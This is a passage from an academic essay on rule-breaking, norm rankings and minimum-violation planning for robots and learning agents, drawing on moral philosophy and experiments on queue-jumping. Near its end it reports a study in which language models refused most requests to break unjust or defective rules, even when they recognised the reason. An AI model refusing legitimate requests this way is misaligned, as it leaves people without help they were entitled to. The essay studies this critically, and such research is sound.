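The automata only register whether a norm is broken, so we need norms that distinguish the robot's push from a tackle. We give "no collision" rank 2, and we give "no force above 20 newtons" and "no force above 200 newtons" rank 1. The push breaks only the 20-newton norm, while the tackle breaks both force norms. If we leave out the task, the scores are as follows.

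| Option | Formula | $b = 10$ | $b = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | $2b$ | 20 | 2,000 |
| Push | $0.98b^2 + b$ | 108 | 981,000 |
| Tackle | $0.99b^2$ | 99 | 990,000 |

The push wins as long as $b$ is below 100. Neufeld and colleagues used $b = 10$ in their experiments. They also recalculated the results with other values of $b$ for the game with the permission and the conflicting obligations. A larger $b$ slightly improved compliance with the higher norm, but the agent ate the forbidden ghost much more often.

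The weaker ordering avoids the garage problem, but $b$ is also an exchange rate. At $b = 10$, avoiding one violation of rank 1 is worth up to 10 percentage points of collision risk. The robot would still push if pushing failed in 10% of cases and tackling in 1%, so the car would hit nine more of every hundred people the robot tried to rescue. That seems far too many to accept for gentler handling. A base of 10 may suit Pac-Man, but a robot would need a value that someone could defend to the people it might fail to save. A single $b$ also sets the same ratio between every pair of neighbouring ranks, although some gaps in importance may be much larger than others.

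The formula only selects among trained policies. During training, the agent still minimises a sum of fixed penalties, so it can learn only policies that are best for some set of weights. It therefore cannot learn compromises like the nudge, which are not best for any set of weights.

### Continuous actions

None of the experiments with normative restraining bolts includes continuous actions, such as a robot arm applying any force from zero to its maximum. Pac-Man has five actions (stop, north, south, east and west), and the merchant also chooses from a short list. DQN as used here could not handle continuous actions, because its network has one output for each action. PPO can in general, but Neufeld and colleagues tested it only on Pac-Man's five actions. They list driving, with more norms, as future work.

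Even with a suitable algorithm, the penalties would distinguish degrees of force only with extra norms, as in Kasenberg and Scheutz's method. Making the penalty proportional to a violation measure from signal temporal logic seems more natural, but it would need new proofs because the 2025 theorems are about the number of violations. The closest result for continuous driving is Huang and colleagues' system, in which a trained network estimates future violations and an ordinary planner chooses the trajectory.

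All the experiments also assume that the labels are correct. Neufeld and colleagues warn that labeling errors would lead to unjustified or missing penalties, which could slow training and make the policy worse. If the robot's camera sometimes detected a car that was not there, the permission would cancel the penalty for those pushes too, and the robot would learn that they carry no penalty.

### Guarantees during and after training

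A shield works from the first step of training. If its model of the environment is correct and the agent starts in the winning region, the agent never violates the formula, however badly it has learned its task. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues relax the need for a model by estimating the probabilities from samples. Their shield guarantees, with high confidence, that the chance of a violation stays below the chosen limit during and after training. The construction needs a finite number of states, or a way of grouping them into finitely many.

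An agent that learns from penalties has to break a norm to find out that breaking it is penalised. A robot should therefore learn in a simulator, and what it learns about pushing will depend on how realistic the simulated people and cars are. Emergencies also need to be common enough in the simulator. If a car threatens someone only once in a million steps, the robot may hardly ever practise the rescue.

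The 2025 theorems apply to the best policy for the given penalties, but they don't show that a neural network will find it. Even that policy minimises an average, so individual violations can still occur. When eating ghosts was banned, the DQN policies still ate about one every 112 games. That is a very good result for a game, but a robot that wrongly pushed someone once every 112 deliveries would be unacceptable. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues similarly say that related methods that adjust the penalties during training often work well but cannot prove that the agent is safe at any given time.

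Penalties and checks can also work together. Neufeld reports earlier experiments in which an agent trained with penalties and then acted under the normative supervisor. The agent got into fewer situations where a violation was unavoidable, and it did better at its task than with the supervisor alone. A robot built this way could learn to shout while the car is still far away, and the supervisor could block any push when no car is coming.

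## Whether least violation has the structure of defeasible moral norms

Minimum-violation planners and policies trained on norms can give the right verdict on the push in front of the car. The robot pushes because waiting would break a more important rule. Perhaps moral norms with justified exceptions work this way in general. As an argument, the claim runs:

1. A breach of a rule is justified only if every available option breaks some rule.
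2. The justified option is the one with the least violation under a fixed ranking or fixed weights.
3. A justified breach still counts as a violation.
4. The agent is required to choose the option with the least violation.
5. So a moral norm that admits justified exceptions works like a rule in a minimum-violation planner.

The first premise matches Halder and colleagues' view that minimum-violation planning should be used only when no plan satisfies every rule. All four premises fit the robot's push, so we need other cases to test them.

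### Justified breaches without a conflict of rules

The robot breaks no rule if it declines to tackle the rugby player who asked to be tackled, so the first premise implies that tackling her would be unjustified. One reply is that her consent removes the duty not to tackle her, so the tackle breaks no rule if the designer has written an exception for consent into the rule. This reply works when someone has actually consented.

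It works less well when the person affected has not consented but surely would. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of taking coffee grounds from a colleague's desk. This may be fine if you know she would agree, perhaps because she will want some of yours another day. But she has not actually agreed, and going without coffee would break no rule.

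In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested a stranger example, in which someone offers a man called Hank money, such as a million dollars, to paint his neighbour's house blue. They propose that people judge such cases by imagining what everyone affected would agree to if they could bargain, and they found judgements that neither fixed rules nor a comparison of outcomes could explain. Letting a robot break rules on this basis would be risky, because it would act on its own prediction that somebody would agree, so it should ask if there is time.

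Some rescues are also permitted but not required. Suppose a human passer-by could push the person out of the road, but the car would probably crush the passer-by's leg. Most people would say she may push but doesn't have to. If she doesn't have to, standing still breaks no rule, while pushing breaks the ban on pushing. The first premise then implies that a heroic rescue is unjustified, which is absurd.

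We could reply that she has both a duty to rescue and a duty not to get herself seriously injured. Both options then break a rule, as the premise requires. But if the two duties have fixed weights, then unless the totals tie exactly, one option has the lower total and the rescue becomes either required or forbidden.

A general duty to do good whenever possible would also cause a problem. Almost everything we do would break it, because we could nearly always be doing more good elsewhere. The condition that every option breaks some rule would then hold nearly all the time, so we could not use it to tell when a breach is justified.

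### One push that prevents five

Suppose five people are each about to shove somebody, and the robot can stop them only by shoving a bystander into their path. All the shoves are equally hard and have no other effects.

| Option | Pushes by the robot | Pushes by other people | All pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hold back | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A planner that minimises the total number of pushes will push the bystander. Many people think the robot should hold back, and the intuition is stronger if we replace the pushes with killings. Robert Nozick called this kind of minimising a "utilitarianism of rights", which treats rights violations as a utilitarian would treat suffering. He held that rights are *side constraints*, which limit what each of us may do even when breaking one would mean fewer violations overall (discussed in Brown 2011, *Consequentialize This*).

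Scheffler (1985) calls such a rule an agent-centred restriction. Roughly, violating the restriction is sometimes impermissible even though doing so would minimise total violations of that same restriction and have no other morally relevant consequences. Scheffler sees an air of paradox in this. If pushes are bad enough to forbid, it seems odd to forbid one push that would prevent five others. This puzzle is called the paradox of deontology, after the moral theories that include such restrictions.

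One answer is that each agent is responsible for its own acts. *Constraints, you, and your victims* (Steuwer 2023) defends a version based on the relation between the agent and the people it would harm. In the example, the bystander would have a complaint against the robot, while the other five would have complaints against whoever pushed them.

#### Whose pushes the planner counts

Whether a planner obeys the constraint depends on its violation measure. Let $n_j(t)$ be the number of pushes by agent $j$ at step $t$, and let $r$ be the robot. We could use any of three measures:

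$$\text{all pushes: } \sum_j \sum_t n_j(t) \qquad \text{own pushes: } \sum_t n_r(t) \qquad \text{own push now: } n_r(\text{now})$$

Rule 1 in the running example covers only the force the robot itself exerts, so a planner with this rule alone would not push. But if a camera system sets the label *push* whenever anyone pushes anyone, "always, no push" also covers other people's pushes, and the rule gives the robot a reason to push to prevent them.

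Rule 2 requires that no vehicle strike a person, whoever is driving, so it does cover what other people do. That seems right for a duty to rescue. The case of a central computer that minimises violations across a fleet is less obvious. It treats all the robots as one agent, so it would have one robot push a bystander to stop five others from pushing people.

#### One push now or five later

Counting only the robot's own pushes doesn't settle every case. Suppose a fault will soon make the robot's arm push five people. Its internal off switch has failed, and someone is standing in front of the emergency stop on the wall. If the robot pushes that person aside now to reach it, it will push one person instead of five.

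A planner that minimizes the robot's own pushes over time will push once now to avoid five pushes later. Ranking the ban on pushing above every other rule makes no difference, because a lexicographic comparison still compares one push with five first. To forbid the present push whatever it would prevent, we have to count only the push at the current step or remove the action altogether. Neufeld and colleagues' normative supervisor removes the action whenever a compliant one, such as standing still, is available.

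Other planners may hold back for worse reasons. One with a short horizon won't predict the later pushes. With Kasenberg and Scheutz's discount of 1% per step, five pushes that are all more than 160 steps away weigh less than one push now.

It is less clear that the robot *should* hold back here. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* (2019) points out that the usual answer, which makes constraints relative to the agent, gives no guidance on whether you may kill one person to prevent yourself from killing five. The robot would be responsible for all six pushes, so it can't hold back on the grounds that the other five would be someone else's responsibility. If the pushes are mild shoves, pushing the person away from the emergency stop seems reasonable. If the one push were lethal, many people would not allow it, even to prevent the robot from killing five others.

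### The footbridge

In Judith Jarvis Thomson's footbridge case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers. You are on a bridge over the track beside a large man whose body would stop the trolley, and the only way to save the five is to push him to his death. Most people think pushing him is wrong.

Suppose a push has penalty $p$ and each person struck by a vehicle adds penalty $w$. The robot rescues the person in the road only if pushing has a lower penalty than waiting, so $p < w$. On the footbridge, pushing has penalty $p + w$, because the trolley hits the man, and waiting has penalty $5w$. Waiting has the lower penalty only if $p > 4w$. No positive $p$ and $w$ meet both conditions, so any penalties that permit the rescue also require the push on the footbridge. A priority order has the same problem, because the rescue requires the collision rule to rank first, and five deaths violate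 that rule more than one does.

We can solve this by adding a rule against pushing someone *into* danger, with a penalty of $c$. The rescue in the road doesn't violate this rule, and on the footbridge, waiting now has a lower total penalty than pushing if $c$ is more than $4w - p$. The robot has to predict whether the person was already in danger before the push, as it did for the exemption in the rewritten ban.

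Putting the new rule at the top of a priority order would make it absolute, so the robot would not push the man even to save a city. Defenders of constraints need not go that far. *On Defending Deontology* (1998) describes a constraint as forbidding a type of action even when it would make the world somewhat better, and leaves open whether this holds in a dire emergency. With weights, setting $c$ to $100w$ would allow the push once it saved slightly more than a hundred people. But a finite weight brings back the objection that the planner treats a prohibition as something to be traded off against other harms.

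#### Reasons that change direction

The footbridge case shows that a ranking needs the right rules. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy's *holism about reasons*, the view that a consideration need not count the same way in every case, raises a deeper doubt. An object's looking red is normally a reason to think it is red. The red lamp in Pollock's example only removed that reason. Dancy describes a drug that reverses it by making blue things look red and red things look blue. If you have taken the drug, an object's looking red is a reason to think it is blue.

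Force might work like this too. In the street, the force of a tackle counts against it, but in rugby training a firm tackle may be better than a feeble one, since the player being tackled wants to practise against firm tackles. A weighted sum can't represent this, because with a positive weight, more force always counts against a trajectory. A lexicographic order can't either, because violating a rule more never improves a trajectory's rank.

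The natural reply is that force was the wrong thing to measure. If the rule forbids force without consent, violating it always counts against an act. Ross would agree that some considerations always count in the same direction, even if others outweigh them. A holist can answer that the revised rule will need further conditions, for instance to cover coercion or consent given on a child's behalf.

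Neither side can settle this dispute by refining one more rule. Holism gives us reason to distrust weights checked in only one kind of situation, but it doesn't prove that a suitable fixed ranking is impossible. Splitting rules by context, as for ambulances, helps only in contexts somebody has thought of.

### What still counts as a violation

After the robot rescues the person in the road, a planner with weights or priorities still records 130 newtons against rule 1, as it should for an outweighed duty. It would also record 380 newtons against rule 1 after a requested tackle, even though the duty no longer existed.

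A rule can also lack force because there is something wrong with it. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, sort reasons for breaking rules into four families:

- The authority behind the rule is illegitimate, for example because it exceeded its jurisdiction.
- The content is defective, for example arbitrary or obsolete.
- The rule is sound, but someone has applied it unfairly, for example retroactively.
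- The rule is valid and properly applied, but the person has a compelling reason to break it, such as urgency.

The third premise fits only the last family well. Suppose a sign still bans robots from a corridor because of building work that finished a year ago. A robot that takes the corridor breaks the rule as written, but it is hard to see whom it has wronged or what its owner would need to make up for.

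A designer could reply that planners should receive only valid rules, with consent already included in the rules' conditions. That is reasonable, but the designer then has to separate cancelled duties from outweighed ones before the planner runs, which isn't always easy. In the coffee example, you would probably tell your colleague what you took and replace it, which suggests that her claim to the coffee still held even though she would have agreed to your taking it.

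The record also can't show that a breach was justified. A driver who speeds, loses control and steers into one person instead of two has chosen the least violation still available, but few people would call the collision justified. A planner can rank the options in such a case, but someone still has to examine how the driver ended up there.

### When several options are permissible

The last premise requires the agent to choose the least violation, but morality is often less strict. If a push of 149 newtons would be enough, a push of 150 is hardly wrong. Xiao and colleagues' provisional pass allows for such small differences.

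A tolerance like this has an odd consequence, which Brown illustrates with a theory that permits any option with at least 80% as much well-being as the best one. Let the robot choose any option that costs at most 25% more than the cheapest:

| Ways of moving the person | Highest permitted cost | Permitted | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A costs 90, B costs 100, C costs 120 | 112.5 | A, B | C |
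| B costs 100, C costs 120 | 125 | B, C | none |

C is impermissible in the first case and permissible in the second, although B is available and permissible in both. Requiring the least violation can't produce this result, because whatever makes B better than C in the first case also does so in the second.

Having the planner select a single option does no harm as long as the planner only controls the robot, since the robot has to do something. It matters more if we use the same ranking to judge a person or another company's vehicle, because we would then condemn acts that are acceptable.

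A rulebook can do better if it leaves some rules unranked relative to each other. Let rule 2, against people being hit, rank above rule 1, against pushing. We add rule 3, that the rescuer should not be seriously injured, and leave it unranked relative to rule 2. If the rescue is safe, pushing is better than waiting, so the rescuer has to push. If the car would crush her leg, pushing violates rule 3 and waiting violates rule 2. Neither option is then better than the other, so she may do either. In both situations, tackling is still worse than pushing, provided that the risk to her is the same.

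This rulebook gives all the right verdicts on the optional rescue, which fixed weights could not. It replaces the last premise with a weaker requirement, that the agent must not choose an option that another one beats. However, it still wrongly records a violation of rule 2 against the passer-by if she stays where she is, even though she had no duty to get hurt.

### Consequentialising

In most of these cases, a new rule or a change in the ranking corrected the verdict. A defender of least violation could take this as evidence that, for any pattern of moral verdicts, some ranking can reproduce it. Philosophers have made the same move, which they call consequentialising, to defend consequentialism, the view that an act is right if and only if its outcome is best.

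James Dreier's recipe, which Brown quotes, is to take whatever features of an action a moral theory treats as important and build them into the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. If it forbids breaking them under any circumstances, avoiding broken promises takes strict priority over everything else. Douglas Portmore is another prominent defender of this approach.

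The recipe suits planners well. *The Rejection of Consequentializing* (Muñoz 2020) distinguishes an act's *narrow* outcome, which contains only its later effects, from its *broad* outcome, which includes the act itself. A trajectory contains actions as well as states, so a violation measure can penalise a push even if the push has no bad effects.

#### Brown's limits

Brown shows that even a generous version of the recipe doesn't cover every moral theory. Let $R_i(A)$ be the set of options that are right for agent $i$ when the available options are $A$. Brown defines consequentialism as the claim that exactly one complete ranking of outcomes exists such that the right options are always the best ones available. With a finite number of options, this is equivalent to three conditions:

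| Condition | Requirement | A view that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent neutrality: $R_i(A) = R_j(A)$ | Given the same options, the same ones are right for everyone | Do not push, even to prevent five pushes by others |
| No moral dilemmas: $R_i(A) \neq \emptyset$ | At least one option is always right | Absolute prohibitions that can conflict |
| Dominance | If $x$ is right and $y$ is wrong in one choice, $y$ is never right in another choice that includes $x$ | Permission to choose anything close to the best |

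Any complete ranking clearly satisfies the conditions. To prove the converse, we construct a ranking from a theory that satisfies them. We say that $y$ is at least as good as $x$ if $y$ is right when the only options are $x$ and $y$.

1. Every pair is ranked, since at least one of the two options has to be right.
2. Suppose the ranking were inconsistent, with $y$ at least as good as $x$, and $z$ at least as good as $y$, but $z$ not at least as good as $x$. Between $x$ and $z$, only $x$ would then be right, so by dominance $z$ is wrong when all three are available.
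3. If $y$ were right among the three, dominance would make $z$ wrong in a choice between $y$ and $z$, but we assumed that it is right. So $y$ is wrong among the three. For the same reason, $x$ is wrong too.
4. None of the three options is right, which contradicts the condition that there are no dilemmas. The ranking is therefore consistent.

Dominance and the absence of dilemmas then ensure that the right options in any larger set are the highest-ranked ones. Agent neutrality makes the ranking the same for everyone.

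Theories that leave room for self-sacrifice can also break dominance. Brown's example is a theory by Ted Sider, in which an act is right if it is best for everyone in total, or best for everyone except the agent. Suppose option 1 gives the agent and one other person a unit of well-being each, option 2 gives a unit only to the other person, and option 3 gives a unit only to the agent. If all three are available, options 1 and 2 are right and option 3 is wrong. If option 1 is removed, options 2 and 3 are both right.

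#### How far the limits apply to planners

Brown's limits restrict planners less than they restrict consequentialism, because each robot can have its own violation measure and so planners need not be agent-neutral. Portmore and others similarly make the value of outcomes relative to the agent. Brown objects that many different rankings then fit the theory equally well, so there is no longer a single good that everyone should maximise. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* disputes this and argues that even an agent-neutral consequentialism can include constraints if it assesses outcomes from a first-person point of view. The dispute is about whether such theories count as consequentialist, which doesn't matter to an engineer who only needs a measure that makes the robot observe the constraints.

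Dominance isn't a serious obstacle either, because a rulebook may leave options unranked, and incomplete rankings need not satisfy dominance. In the passer-by's case, for instance, waiting is right and tackling is wrong if she can also push, but both are right if tackling is her only way to save the person. Brown acknowledges this point about incomplete rankings, but has other reasons not to define consequentialism in a way that allows them.

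Moral dilemmas are harder to represent. A planner with a finite number of options always has at least one that no other option ranks above, so "least violation" can never imply that every option is wrong. Brown finds dilemmas implausible and counts their exclusion in consequentialism's favour. Anyone who agrees with Williams that a person can be wrong whichever promise they keep will need to add something to the ranking, such as a threshold of violation above which no option counts as right.

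#### Reproducing verdicts without explaining them

Muñoz objects that consequentialising undermines the reason for being a consequentialist. According to Muñoz, consequentialism is appealing because it seems that producing the best outcome can't be wrong. That thought is compelling only if acting is nothing more than producing outcomes. In the footbridge case, pushing the man has better effects than not pushing him, since one person dies instead of five. To call the push worse anyway, the consequentialiser has to say that killing is bad in itself, apart from its effects. But then there is more to an act than the effects it produces, and the original thought is no longer compelling.

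This is a good objection to a moral theory, but it doesn't show that a planner will behave badly, because an engineer doesn't need to believe that only outcomes matter. Brown's definition of consequentialism also requires only that the right acts be the ones with the best outcomes, not that the outcomes explain why those acts are right.

The lack of an explanation does matter when a new case comes up. Suppose the man on the footbridge is standing on a trapdoor, and the robot can drop him onto the track by pressing a button. The robot applies no force to him, so neither rule about pushing applies. That leaves only the rule against people being hit, and the robot presses the button. Someone who objected to the push because it uses the man as a buffer would object just as much to the button, but the ranking reproduced only their verdict on the push and not the reason for it.

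We could add a rule about trapdoors, or a broader one against putting anyone in danger for the sake of others. The broader rule is better because it covers cases nobody has listed, but we can find it only by asking what was wrong with the push. Thomson's objection to specificationism therefore applies here too.

The objection applies most strongly to a ranking that someone has adjusted case by case. A ranking with a few general rules that predicts verdicts on new cases would be more convincing, even without a complete theory. Whether such a ranking exists depends partly on which considerations people use when they decide that a rule may be broken.

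### Judgements about jumping a queue

In the most detailed study of this, *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) asked people when it is acceptable to jump a queue. They recruited 407 participants online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about a queue at a deli (12 scenarios), a single bathroom (7) or airport security (6). In one scenario, a customer has dropped a soup spoon and wants another. In others, a customer with diabetes urgently needs sugar, or a traveller's flight leaves in 20 minutes.

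Participants said yes or no to whether the person could jump the queue. They also rated how much better or worse off this would make that person, the first, middle and last people in the queue, and everyone in the queue combined. They then said what would happen if everyone in that situation jumped the queue, and how likely the situation was. Half gave their verdicts before the ratings and half afterwards, and the order made no detectable difference in any scenario.

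The share of people who said yes varied gradually between scenarios, which doesn't fit a flat ban or a ban with one exception. Under a flat ban, most people would have said no in every scenario. Under a ban with one exception, for people who don't want the main service (a purchase, the toilet or a security check), the scenarios would have fallen into two clear groups.

Several factors predicted permission:

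- People were less likely to allow queue-jumping if they thought it would make others worse off. The answer to "what if everyone did this?" had the strongest correlation with their verdicts.
- The benefit to the person jumping the queue had no clear influence.
- Verdicts at the airport differed from those at the deli and the bathroom, which did not differ detectably from each other.

The second finding is surprising, since urgent need seems like the best reason to let someone through. But ratings of the benefit hardly varied with the reason for jumping the queue, so the question about benefit may not have measured urgency. The airport result is also hard to interpret, because the reasons people gave for jumping the queue differed between the three places.

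Awad and colleagues then built a model to predict each participant's verdict. For each rating, it looks up what most people with a similar rating decided. It predicts the majority of these verdicts, using the location to break ties. The model was right 78.7% of the time. Of two standard methods, XGBoost did equally well and a single support vector machine was right 71.2% of the time. However, the model used each participant's own ratings, whereas a robot would first have to estimate who would be worse off and by how much.

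The results count against the first premise, at least as a description of how people judge. Waiting for a new spoon breaks no rule, so there was no conflict to resolve, yet people still considered whether skipping the queue was acceptable. The study can't test the last premise, because participants judged only whether skipping the queue was allowed, not whether it was required.

#### What if everyone did it?

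Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) later tested that question more directly in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*. They showed people clips of a simple video game in which eight characters queue to collect water. In each of 39 maps, one character leaves the queue and heads straight for the water. One group of 49 people judged whether this was morally acceptable, and another group of 50 judged what would happen if everybody did it.

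The researchers also computed an answer by simulation. Each character takes a short path to the water and treats the others as obstacles. If $M(w)$ measures how well things go in a simulated run $w$, the score for "everyone does it" is the average of $M(w)$ over several runs:

$$\mathrm{Univ}_M = \mathbb{E}\,[M(w)]$$

On one map in an experiment by Kwon and colleagues, two characters at a time can use a narrow path to a well, and a third slips in from the back of the queue. This raises overall welfare, makes the finishing times more equal and harms others only slightly, but participants still judged it wrong. The path would jam if everyone did the same. Across the experiment, Kwon and colleagues found that what would happen if everyone did the same played an important role in participants' judgments, alongside actual outcomes.

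This is a problem for the second premise as planners usually apply it. A violation measure depends on the trajectory the robot would actually bring about, and in that trajectory only one character leaves the queue. To include the other consideration, the planner would have to simulate a second world in which everyone else acts the same way. The experiment shows that this is possible, but none of the planners described earlier does it.

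The evidence has mostly come from English speakers living in the United States. *How universal is universalization?* extends the tests to other countries.

#### Language models

Researchers have also studied whether language models can judge when to break a rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in 2022, on a set of possible exceptions called MoralExceptQA, models predicted people's judgements better when they first reasoned step by step. The survey also reports that larger models' preferences about unavoidable accidents broadly match average human preferences but are much stronger. Where people are divided, a model may choose the same option almost every time. Strict priority orders similarly exaggerate small differences.

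Pattison and colleagues tested whether models would help users break rules that don't deserve obedience. In one request, a journalist asks for help getting around an authoritarian government's censorship. A language model wrote 1,290 requests, including a control group in which the rules were just, and automated checks and human review filtered out unsuitable ones. Across 18 model configurations, the models refused 75.4% of requests to break rules that were defective, unfairly applied or subject to a justified exception. They engaged with the reason against the rule in 57.5% of cases but often refused anyway.

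The models could often recognise a reason to break the rule without acting on it. This failure differs from having the wrong ranking, since a better ranking would not help a system that ignores it. But a refusal doesn't always show poor moral judgement, because a model has only the user's account. The study dates from April 2026, and developers have since released several newer models.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that extra context moved most models towards breaking rules, by an amount that depended on the rule and the kind of context. For "do not kill", details about consequences produced an average shift of 0.101 on the paper's index, and details about relationships only 0.041. For "do not break your promises", the two shifts were almost equal, at 0.127 and 0.129, and for "do not cheat", details about consequences made almost no difference. If every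 kind of reason had a fixed weight, we might expect relationships to matter less than consequences for promises too. The scenarios also differed from rule to rule, so this is only weak evidence for holism. One way to test holism is to keep the scenario the same and change only the rule or the reason for breaking it.
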